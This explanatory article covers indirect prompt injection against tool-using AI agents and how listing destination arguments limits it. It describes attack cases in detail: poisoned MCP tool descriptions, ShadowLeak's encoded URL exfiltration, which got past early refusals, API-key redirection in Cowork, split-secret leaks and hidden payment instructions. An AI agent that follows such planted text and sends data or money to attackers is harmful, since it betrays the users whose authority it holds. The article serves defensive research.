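# How Prompt Injection Redirects an AI Agent's Data, and How Tool Design Limits It

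## How a tool call decides where data goes

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, in which the model calls tools and reads what they return. These tools may send mail, search a company's files or pay an invoice. A chatbot that obeys a planted instruction produces a bad answer, but an agent can also send the user's files to a stranger, using a tool that the user deliberately switched on.

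How much harm such an attack does depends heavily on the few fields in the agent's tool calls that set where data goes. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* with an ordinary office task. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague at an address the user supplies.

### One tool call, step by step

Before anything else happens, the application shows the model a list of its tools. Each entry is a tool schema: a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its purpose and its arguments, which are the blanks the model has to fill in. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the company's system inserts these schemas into the system message, the block of text that carries the developer's own instructions. A schema for the mail tool, cut down to the essentials, might read:

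```
name:         send_email
description:  Send an email from the user's account.
arguments:    recipient (text)   The address to send to.
              body (text)        The message.
```

The model now has the schemas and the user's request. For the summary task, it first calls a page-fetching tool with the page's address as the argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, program code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. Here, the application fetches the page and adds its text to what the model reads next. The model writes a summary, then calls the mail tool with the colleague's address as the recipient and the summary as the body. The application sends the mail and returns the result. The loop ends when the model answers without asking for another tool.

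Very little in this loop checks the recipient. The sample code in OpenAI's guide, for a similar tool, takes the address and body from the model's request and passes them to the mail function. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that forces the model's arguments to fit the schema, but it constrains only their form, and an attacker's address is as valid as the colleague's. The mail goes to whatever address the model supplies. Anthropic notes that the model receives the schema and the result but never the code that runs in between. The model therefore cannot change a value that the code fills in by itself.

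### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

When the model writes the second call, its context (all the text it is working from) includes the user's request and the full text of a page that anybody could have written. Suppose the page's author has added a line asking for the summary to be sent somewhere else. The model should treat that line as material to summarise, and often does. It cannot do so reliably, because the request and the page reach it as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes these pieces of text as glued together before the model gets them.

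Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker plants instructions in data that the application is likely to retrieve, without interacting with the application directly. In work on agents, "prompt injection" usually means this indirect form.

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the text is never run as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has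 no such grammar. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that a language model only ever predicts the next token, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will find a complete fix.

Models get labels that distinguish the system message, the user's words and the output of tools, but these labels can be minimal. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies, a tool result goes in a message with the role "user", and a block type within that message identifies it as tool output.

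Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much such labels affect a model's internal activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the label. When they relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output and ran the probe on four open-weight models, it still rated the text, on average, 76 to 88% likely to be the user's and at most 20% likely to be a tool's, because the models were relying on the style of the text. In a further test, an agent with access to a private file had to summarise a web page containing an instruction to upload that file. Across 1,000 attempts, the researchers kept the instruction fixed and varied the wording around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the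 model's activations represented the instruction as least like user text, and in 70% where they represented it as most like user text. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may be better at distinguishing user text from tool output.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that better training will finish the job. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who has to guess, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

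½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of trusted text differ from those of untrusted text. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. The error therefore reaches zero only if the overlap vanishes. For single words it plainly does not, since "write" has the same initial representation in a user's request and on a web page. For the deeper layers, where a model represents words in context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it, though the probe readings above suggest that the assumption is fair.

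They also argue that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that selects the model's actions, and that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of re-encoding a message. They conclude that no safeguard working only inside this type of model can guarantee that it stops every attack. The theorem doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply to checks outside the model, such as code that allows or blocks a tool call.

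Attack success rates have dropped a long way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of the company's automated indirect injections, up from 96.23%. Roughly one attempt in 476 still succeeds, and an attempt may require only an email. If attempts were independent, 330 of them would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. Willison calls the 95% catch rate that vendors advertise for their filters a failing grade by the standards of web security.

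### What the page may set and what it may not

In the summary task, the page's text should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Yet the model supplies both values in the same call, after reading the page.

A destination argument, such as the recipient, decides who or what receives data or money. Web addresses, account numbers and credentials are also destination arguments. Credentials count because a file that an agent uploads with an attacker's key goes to the attacker's storage. A payload argument, such as the body, carries content. Redirection is an injection that sends data or money to a destination the user did not intend. Fan and colleagues use a wider term, "authority-bearing" arguments, which also covers, for example, shell commands and database queries. In their account, hostile text in the context becomes dangerous only when it determines an authority-bearing argument.

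*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools into AI applications. An assistant had access to the user's WhatsApp account through one set of tools and to an innocuous-looking "fact of the day" tool supplied by the attacker. Some time after installation, the attacker changed that tool's description, which the model reads along with every other schema, to include instructions for altering the recipient of outgoing WhatsApp messages and attaching the user's message history. The WhatsApp tool worked as its makers intended. The application displayed the call with a button to cancel it, but the stolen text was beyond the right-hand edge of the window. Willison adds that the attacker's tool may not be necessary, because an incoming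 WhatsApp message could carry similar instructions.

Fan and colleagues prove that no rule which passes or blocks whole calls can handle both the attack and the legitimate request correctly. David C passes on an attractive rule of this kind, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. Strangers cannot send mail from the user's account, so an agent that has read a stranger's web page cannot either. In the summary task, this rule stops the attacker but also prevents the agent from sending the colleague the summary. Allowing the call makes the attack possible again.

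### The confused deputy

Programs were in this position long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

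Hardy traced the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which write. This is why it is called a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In this case, the customer controlled a destination argument, the name of the file to write to.

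An agent is in a similar position. It acts with the user's authority over a mailbox, a set of files, and perhaps a bank account. The author of a web page has no such authority, but can use the user's if the page's content can determine who receives an email the agent sends.

Permission checks on the user's account do not catch this, because they only test whether the account may take the action. The mail server checks that the request comes from a logged-in account, and it does. It may also check that the account is allowed to write to outside addresses, which it is, because people need to. The request does not show that the address came from the page and not from the user, so the server has no sign of the misuse.

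Hardy found that the obvious patches to the compiler fail. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking writes to the billing file would not protect the other sensitive files in its directory, and somebody would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy favoured capabilities instead. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of typing its name, and they could give only tokens they held.

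According to David C, engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to judge the impact of an injection by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to focus on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system does. By that measure, a mail tool that accepts any recipient is much more useful to an attacker than one that can write only to a single colleague.

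### Three conditions for data theft

Redirecting an email does no harm if the email contains only a summary of a public web page, which the attacker probably wrote himself. In June 2025 Willison named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data, which he called the "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside.

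The summary task alone meets the last two conditions. If the agent also has a tool for reading the user's mailbox, as any serious mail assistant will, it meets all three, because planted instructions can now make it include old emails in a message as well as change the recipient. One of the test applications that Greshake and colleagues built in 2023 could read web pages, read and send email, and look through an address book. They used its mail tools to show an injection forwarding itself to the user's contacts. A single package can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public issues that anyone can file, had access to private repositories, and could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had found there.

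Stealing money requires less access than stealing private data. An agent that reads and pays invoices can send the user's money to an attacker without opening a private file, as long as text on an invoice can set the account number.

The first two conditions are hard to remove, because access to private data is one of the most common purposes of tools, and most of an assistant's work involves reading what other people have written. Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found this type of vulnerability, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data got out. Finding every such route is hard, because a tool can leak data to an attacker by making a web request, loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

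## Finding every argument that can set a destination

The search starts with the tool schemas, because they list every value the model can set in a tool call. A developer can first separate the tools that only read from those that change or send something, then work out what each argument decides. The result is an inventory of all the arguments, with a mark on each one that can set a destination.

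Finding every argument that can set a destination is usually manageable. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment where agents handle simulated office work, banking, Slack messages and travel bookings, has 74 tools. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, Fan and colleagues took 75 minutes, about five per tool, to set up rules for what each argument may contain.

### Separating tools that read from tools that act

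*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), a defence for agents that run on small models, sorts tools using two fixed lists of verbs. It checks the first verb in a tool's name and the first verb in its description. If both are reading verbs, such as "get", "search" or "list", the tool counts as read-only. If either is an effect verb, such as "send", "pay" or "share", it counts as a writing tool. Any other tool stays unclassified, and the agent may not use it.

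*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses finer labels, including communication, financial, external writing and deletion. These help a developer see which tools can move something out of the user's control. A deletion tool, for example, can do serious damage but doesn't send the user's files to anyone.

A read-only tool can leak data. Fetching a web page sends a request to the server named in the address, and the address can contain other text too. Xu and colleagues therefore treat any argument whose name contains a word such as "url", "link" or "website" as a destination, even in a read-only tool. An email's number in the user's own mailbox doesn't need to be treated as a destination, because opening the email sends nothing to an outsider.

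Tools often come from third parties, so the developer should mark destination arguments in a reviewed copy of the schemas. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) describes poisoned tool descriptions that lead a model to fill in an attacker's value while it carries out a legitimate request. Li and colleagues therefore have the checking code use a separate, reviewed list. The agent still sees descriptions that a third party may have supplied, but those descriptions cannot alter the list.

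### What each argument decides

Fan and colleagues sort arguments into six roles by what each argument's value does when the tool runs. They give each role a default rule about where the value came from.

| Role | What the argument does | Typical examples | Acceptable origin by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Sets where the action is directed | Recipient, attendee, account, web address, file path | The user's request or a more trusted source |
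| Command | Gives the tool something to execute | Shell command, database query that changes data | Trusted settings or the user's request, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Gives access to an account | Password, token, API key | Trusted settings only |
| Content | Carries text | Message body, summary, report | Any source, including outside text |
| Selector | Picks out an object | Identifier, filter, search term | Depends on the tool |
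| Control | Changes how the tool behaves | Mode, overwrite flag | A cautious default for each tool |

An API key is a secret string that identifies the account making a request to an online service. The default is stricter for credentials than for targets. A user may name a recipient in a request, but the application should supply the key.

An argument's role does not always show whether it can set a destination. Targets and credentials can both determine where data ends up. A command can contain a destination, such as the address to which a line of shell code uploads a file. A control argument sets a destination if it determines who can open a document. Selectors usually determine which data leaves, and so how useful a redirected message is to the attacker. The inventory therefore needs to record whether each argument can set a destination, as well as its role.

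Attackers can also target selectors. Xu and colleagues planted records that matched the user's description of an object, such as a file with the requested name, along with an injection pointing to the planted record. Undefended agents changed, deleted or emailed the planted record in 49 of 104 runs. The intended recipient may then get the wrong file, which is a real failure but doesn't send the user's data to a stranger.

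An argument's name is only a rough guide to its role. Fan and colleagues note that "query" may hold harmless search text in one tool and an instruction that changes a database in another. A "path" may be text in a report, or it may determine where a tool writes a file. The developer therefore has to check what each tool does with the value.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether roles help, using AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. When their checking program required a trusted origin for every argument, all the attacks failed, but the agent completed only 14 tasks. When it accepted outside text everywhere, the agent completed 18 tasks and 25 attacks failed. With roles, the agent again completed 18 tasks, and 26 attacks failed. These differences are small. The effect was much larger in controlled scenarios that mixed trusted and untrusted values in one call, where removing the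 roles cut the share of legitimate work completed from 100% to 40% without improving security.

### Calls the user never requested

An injection can cause the agent to make a new tool call. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a Slack conversation, and one message tells the agent to find a private document and send it to an outside address. The attacker chooses the tool, the recipient and the document. The user's request contains no recipient, so there is nothing to compare the attacker's recipient with.

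Xu and colleagues recorded a similar case in AgentDojo's simulated bank. The user asked for a password change, but the undefended agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, also read an injection and sent money to the attacker. The inventory has to cover every tool the agent can call, because a developer who listed only the tools needed for typical tasks might have left out the payment tool.

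Attackers already publish text of this kind. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, July 2026) describes two active campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One targets coding assistants that search for a fake Python library, using a site that looks like ordinary technical documentation. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* reports that the documentation hides a payment scam. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at another security company, Forcepoint, found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction for agents that can make payments. Because the attacker specifies the whole transaction, the attack needs only an agent with a payment tool, whatever the user has asked it to do. These findings show that attackers are trying the method, but not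 how often it succeeds.

In AgentDojo, Li and colleagues count 524 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal in which the attack needs an additional tool, and 85 in which it can reuse a tool the task already requires. This ratio reflects how the benchmark's designers built their tests, so it is a poor guide to what real attackers prefer.

### Changed values and added recipients

An injection can work inside a tool call that the user requested. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a stated amount to the recipient named in a particular bill. A message from elsewhere tells the agent to use a different account. The agent still calls the payment tool with the correct amount but the wrong account number.

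Restricting which tools the agent may use does little against this, because the task needs the payment tool. Li and colleagues tested AgentDojo's tool filter, a defence that removes tools a task does not appear to need. The filter substantially reduced attacks that required another tool, but it left agents noticeably more exposed to attacks that changed a value inside a permitted call.

The account number is also awkward because the correct one is in a document, and the user may never type it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like this context-dependent, meaning that the agent is allowed to act on what it finds while working. The paper reviews 78 papers on attacks and defences and finds that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. Such benchmarks favour defences that ignore outside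 text. For a real agent, the inventory should record where the correct value of each destination comes from. For the payment tool, this may be the user's request, a list of approved suppliers or the bill itself. If it is the bill, anyone who can alter it can change which account is paid.

An injection can also add a recipient while keeping the original one. Email tools commonly accept a list of addresses, and some have separate arguments for CC and BCC. The intended recipient still gets the expected message, so neither they nor the user has an obvious reason to suspect anything. A check that the intended address is present will also pass. The developer therefore has to mark every address in the list as a destination, along with the CC and BCC fields and the attendee list of a calendar invitation.

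A destination can be a place as well as a person. MITRE's attack-technique entry *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists an inbox, a document and a server as places where an attacker may collect data, and also mentions updates to customer records. If an outsider can read a shared document, the identifier for the document to edit is a destination, even though its name makes it look like a selector.

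### Data packed into a web address

The host name in a web address determines which server receives the request, and the rest of the address can carry text to that server. An agent that requests a page from an attacker's server, even just to read it, can therefore send private data in the address.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack of this kind on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that compiles reports from websites and connected accounts. Radware connected the agent to a Gmail inbox in which one email contained an employee's name and address. The attacker only had to send that inbox another email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for research on the day's messages, the agent read both emails and then opened a URL that contained the employee's details. The attacker had set one argument, the URL passed to the browsing tool.

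The first attempts failed because the agent refused or the system blocked the request. After several revisions, the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The final version had the model encode the personal details before putting them in the address, so the software that made the request received only a string that looked meaningless. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's company could not have detected it by monitoring its own network. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

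*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted text causes such requests when an assistant previews web pages automatically. The assistant ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model. When the user mentioned a page, the assistant fetched it and put its title, description and text into the model's context. The user always asked for a summary. The researchers also placed a secret in the context and set up a server to record anything the assistant sent to the attacker.

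The experiment varied where the injection appeared (the page's body, title, description or link text), whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the injection asked for the secret whole or split across four requests. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times. The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in 95% of those cases the answer shown to the user contained no sign of it. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted that server, which is good evidence that the injections caused the requests.

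Attacks that asked for the whole secret produced a request in 238 of 240 runs. Splitting the secret reduced this to 185 of 240 but made the leak harder to spot. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of runs when the secret was whole and 26% when it was split. A filter that examines each request separately could easily miss the fragments.

Lan and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker favourable conditions. The secret was in plain view, the system message contained little beyond the tool format, and the model was small. A production system might resist more of these attacks. Other models have the same weakness, though. Xu and colleagues tested eight other open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, using injected instructions to fetch an attacker's address. Without a defence, 85 of 168 attempts succeeded.

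Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the number of leaking runs from 30 to 20, and wrapping that content in warning tags made no difference. Using both left 17 leaking runs. An allowlist, which refuses any destination not on a fixed list, stopped every leak because ordinary code checked the address before sending the request. Two filters that looked for secrets in the address also stopped every leak, but their results are difficult to interpret. The number of runs with an attempted request also fell, to seven under one filter and zero under the other, and a filter that acts after the model has written its request should not affect that number.

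Some requests have no tool schema because the model never calls a tool to make them. Radware mentions earlier attacks, including EchoLeak, in which data leaked when the user's screen displayed attacker-controlled content such as an image. The inventory therefore also needs entries for automatic previews and image loading.

### Sharing settings and credentials

A file-sharing tool may take a file, a person and an access level as arguments. Changing the access level from "named people" to "anyone with the link" makes the file available to a much larger group, even if the person argument stays the same. The access level determines who can receive the data, although it looks like a minor option in the schema.

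The security firm PromptArmor found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could retrieve links that let anyone who opened them download the file. Putting such a link in a message can have much the same effect as attaching the file.

An attacker can use a credential to receive the data even if the request goes to a legitimate host. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates this in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for everyday office work. Cowork runs code in an isolated environment that blocks most outgoing connections. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that this restriction is meant to help protect users from data theft by prompt injection. However, the list of permitted hosts included Anthropic's own service.

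PromptArmor gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file that contained hidden text and posed as a "skill", a set of instructions that users can add to the agent. When the user asked for an analysis of the documents, the agent uploaded the largest one it could find to Anthropic's file-storage service. It used an API key that the attacker had supplied, so the service put the document in the attacker's account. That document included financial figures and partial social security numbers. The agent never needed a person's approval.

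PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which the firm describes as more resistant to injections, leaked customer records by the same route. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* reports a separate attack, in a session with no added tools, that sent private conversations out through Anthropic's file service.

In the Cowork attack, the model put the host, the key and the file name in one shell command. An inventory that looked only for arguments called "recipient" or "api_key" would have missed the command argument. Any argument that accepts a command needs a destination mark if the command can reach a network.

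### How well software can do the marking

Xu and colleagues also use fixed rules to mark arguments. They treat every argument of a writing tool as an "authority" argument unless the schema shows that it is free text, a date or time, or a choice from fixed options. Authority arguments determine whom or what an action affects, so they include amounts and object identifiers as well as destinations.

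To check the rules, the researchers had a language model label AgentDojo's tools and arguments independently. The model's labels matched the rules' labels for all 74 tools, and the researchers also checked the tool labels by hand. For the 79 arguments in writing tools, 57 labels matched. The rules were stricter than the model on five arguments, including an event's location and the name of a new file. The model labelled the other 17 as authority, while the rules classed them as dates or options. The rules classed none of the model's authority arguments as payload.

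Some of this disagreement comes from the labels. The language model could choose only between "authority" and "payload", while the rules had separate classes for dates and options. Most of the 17 concern the timing of events, reservations and payments, which an attacker cannot use to redirect data. One is a permission setting for a shared file, which counts as a missed destination in an inventory. CapLite limits the damage by accepting only options that match the user's request.

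The test is also fairly lenient. Xu and colleagues used the office tools for development, so agreement on those tools is weak evidence that the rules will work elsewhere. On the other three sets of tools, the rules and the model agreed on 37 of 52 arguments. The labels came from a language model, which may also make mistakes.

Fan and colleagues tried a harder task, assigning all six roles to the arguments of 20 real MCP tools. Their software applies rules to names and descriptions, falls back on cautious defaults, and can use a language model where the schema is ambiguous. It assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time. That is good enough for a first draft, but at that rate, an agent whose tools have 80 arguments would have about ten assigned the wrong role.

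### Which errors are dangerous

When a developer labels a tool's arguments as destinations or content, the kind of mistake matters more than the overall error rate. If the developer marks a message body as a destination, the agent may refuse to send a summary of a web page, or may ask the user to approve it first. This is annoying, but somebody will notice. If the developer marks the recipient as content, the mistake is easy to miss because the agent works normally until an attacker supplies an address.

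Fan and colleagues simulated both mistakes. Marking every target as content lowered the agent's security score from 100% to 40%, though the agent still completed all legitimate work. Marking all content as targets left the security score at 100% but lowered the share of legitimate work completed to 40%. Ordinary testing would reveal only the second mistake.

Random errors did much less harm. When Fan and colleagues randomly gave 10% of arguments the wrong role, security was 94.5% and the agent completed 95.5% of its legitimate work. Even with 50% wrong, security was 88%, partly because backup rules caught some mistakes. Real errors are unlikely to be this evenly spread, since a rule that is wrong about a word will be wrong in every tool where that word appears. In the AgentDojo tests, wrong roles mainly caused Fan and colleagues' software to block legitimate calls, which is safer than allowing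 malicious ones.

Mistaking a writing tool for a reading tool can be worse than misreading one argument, because most of the tool's arguments then go unchecked. This can happen under *CapLite*, which lists "return" as a reading verb because many programs use it to mean "give back a result". By the published rules, a shop's `return_item` tool with the description "Return an item for a refund" would count as read-only, although it changes an order and may move money.

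A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with what the software has marked as harmless, checking the read-only tools first and then the content and control arguments. Users will usually report the opposite mistake, where something harmless is marked as dangerous, because it makes the agent refuse to work.

### An inventory for an email, calendar and file agent

The following agent has eight tools with 23 arguments in total, ten of which can set a destination. It can search mail, read files, open web pages, send email, create calendar events, save and share files, and upload files to a storage service. Dates don't clearly fit any of the six roles, so the table lists them under control.

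| Tool and argument | Role | Destination? | Where the right value comes from | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail`: query | Selector | No | User's request | Bring more private emails into the context |
| `read_file`: file | Selector | No | User's request or a file search | Bring another private file into the context |
| `open_page`: url | Target | **Yes** | User's request | Send data to a server inside the address |
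| `send_email`: to, cc, bcc | Target | **Yes** | User's request or address book | Replace or add a recipient |
| `send_email`: attachments | Selector | No | User's request or a file search | Attach a different private file |
| `send_email`: subject, body | Content | No | Any material relevant to the task | Put false or private text in the message |
| `create_event`: attendees | Target | **Yes** | User's request or address book | Send the invitation and its notes to an outsider |
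| `create_event`: start, end | Control | No | User's request or an email | Move the meeting |
| `create_event`: title, location, notes | Content | No | Any material relevant to the task | Mislead the people invited |
| `save_file`: folder | Target | **Yes** | User's request or a default setting | Put private text in a folder that outsiders can open |
| `save_file`: text | Content | No | Any material relevant to the task | Save false or private text |
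| `share_file`: file | Selector | No | User's request | Expose a different file |
| `share_file`: person | Target | **Yes** | User's request or address book | Give an outsider access |
| `share_file`: access level | Control | **Yes** | User's request or a default setting | Open the file to anyone with the link |
| `upload_file`: server | Target | **Yes** | Application settings | Send the file to another server |
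| `upload_file`: api_key | Credential | **Yes** | Application settings | Put the file in the attacker's account |
| `upload_file`: file | Selector | No | User's request | Upload a different private file |

The fixed rules of Xu and colleagues would catch most of these destinations, but a person should check the result because the rules could miss two entries. "Open" is on neither of their verb lists, so `open_page` could remain unclassified, and the developer would quickly notice that the agent couldn't use it. But if the access level is a choice from fixed options, the rules would class it as control, and the agent's normal behaviour wouldn't reveal that it also needs a destination mark.

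## Measuring how often an agent can be redirected

An inventory of destination arguments shows where redirection could happen. To measure how often it does, a tester plants an injection in something the agent will read, gives the agent an ordinary task, and checks where the data or money went. Researchers use fake mailboxes and bank accounts, so nobody loses anything when an attack works. Running the same test before and after a change to the agent shows whether the change helped and whether it made the agent less useful to the user.

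### Two simulated environments

Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four suites, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals. In the banking suite, for example, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, and an attacker wants it to send money to the attacker's account. The simulated data contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the test program inserts the injection there. The program pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, which gave 629 pairs in the first version and gives 949 in version 1.2.2.

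| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see which emails went out and which payments went through. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a further check, in which the agent receives each attacker goal as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't complete the goal even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the injection.

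AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short and predictable. To pay a bill, for example, an agent can plan to read the file and send the money before it opens anything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, compared with all 60 tasks in its own benchmark. The AgentDyn tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. They are combined with 28 attacker goals to make 560 pairs of task and attack. AgentDyn also includes harmless instructions that the agent must follow, such as a shop's request for a one-time code, so a defence can't do well by ignoring every instruction.

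AgentDyn's tasks more often require the agent to find the recipient in what it reads. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines one in which the user wants a list of login keys sent to Alice Miller, whose address is somewhere in the inbox. Such tasks make AgentDyn a harder test of redirection because the correct address and the attacker's can both arrive in an email.

### Three measures

Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

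A tester needs all three, because an agent that does nothing is never redirected. On AgentDyn, one defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance had an attack success rate of zero with all 12 models that Li, Wen and colleagues tried, but the agents using it also completed none of the users' tasks.

Utility under attack can be misleading too. Debenedetti and colleagues counted a run only if the agent completed the user's task without any side effects from the attack, but some later papers drop that condition. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports both versions for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Under attack, the model completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, but only 39.6% of runs were both complete and free of compromise. In another 21.5% of runs, it did what both the user and the attacker wanted. These attacks are probably the hardest for a user to notice, since the requested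 work still gets done.

### What counts as a redirection

Defences often block a tool call, such as one that sends an email, after the model has written it. If the blocked call remains in the transcript, a scoring program that searches the transcript will count the attack as successful even though no email was sent.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026), a paper on a defence that checks destinations, separates these cases. Its trace count includes every run in which an attacker's call appears in the transcript, while its executed count includes only those in which the simulated environment changed. For one defence on the Slack suite, the trace count was 22 of 105 runs and the executed count was 13. The defence stopped the attack in the other nine.

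What Lim and colleagues call the raw count is AgentDojo's own check, limited to effects that were really executed. They then calculate an in-scope count, which leaves out two kinds of raw success that are not redirection:

- The user had already named the target. If a user asks the agent to write to Alice and the injection also asks for a message to Alice, the message hasn't gone to an unintended recipient.
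- The attacker's goal has no recipient at all, such as making the agent recommend a particular hotel in its answer.

In these experiments, the rule about named targets never removed a success. The rule about goals without a recipient lowered the number of successes for an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent in the travel suite from 42 of 140 runs (30.0%) to 32 (22.9%). Xu and colleagues deal with the same problem by leaving out the 20 pairs whose goal is only a sentence in the answer, so they calculate attack success over 929 pairs instead of 949.

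The in-scope count is the right one for judging a control on destinations, but a developer should also keep the raw count because a planted hotel recommendation still harms the user. AgentDojo's code can miss a redirection. In one set of 144 banking runs, it detected one successful attack, but Lim and colleagues found a second payment to an account the attacker supplied.

### How often undefended agents fail

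Xu and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on undefended agents built on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. The attack succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 runs, or 16.7%. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 model families, the success rate rose with model size. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that more capable models were often easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection has worked.

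Lim and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models on each of the four suites. The mean in-scope rate over these 12 combinations was 30.5%, but rates ranged from 2.0% for the smaller Qwen model on Workspace to 72.4% for the larger one on Slack. Because the rates vary so much, the average depends on how it is calculated. For GPT-4o-mini, the mean of the four suite rates is 40%, but pooling its 949 runs gives 30% because more than half are in the Workspace suite, where attacks seldom worked.

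Ma, Xiao and colleagues found that attacks on AgentDyn succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini 49.6% of the time. Li, Wen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, got 50.0% overall, with 28.9% on shopping tasks and 80.0% on daily-life tasks. Ma, Xiao and colleagues also tried attacks that spread a goal over several emails, calendar entries and files, so that no single item looks suspicious. On AgentDojo's suites, these attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini 71.0% of the time.

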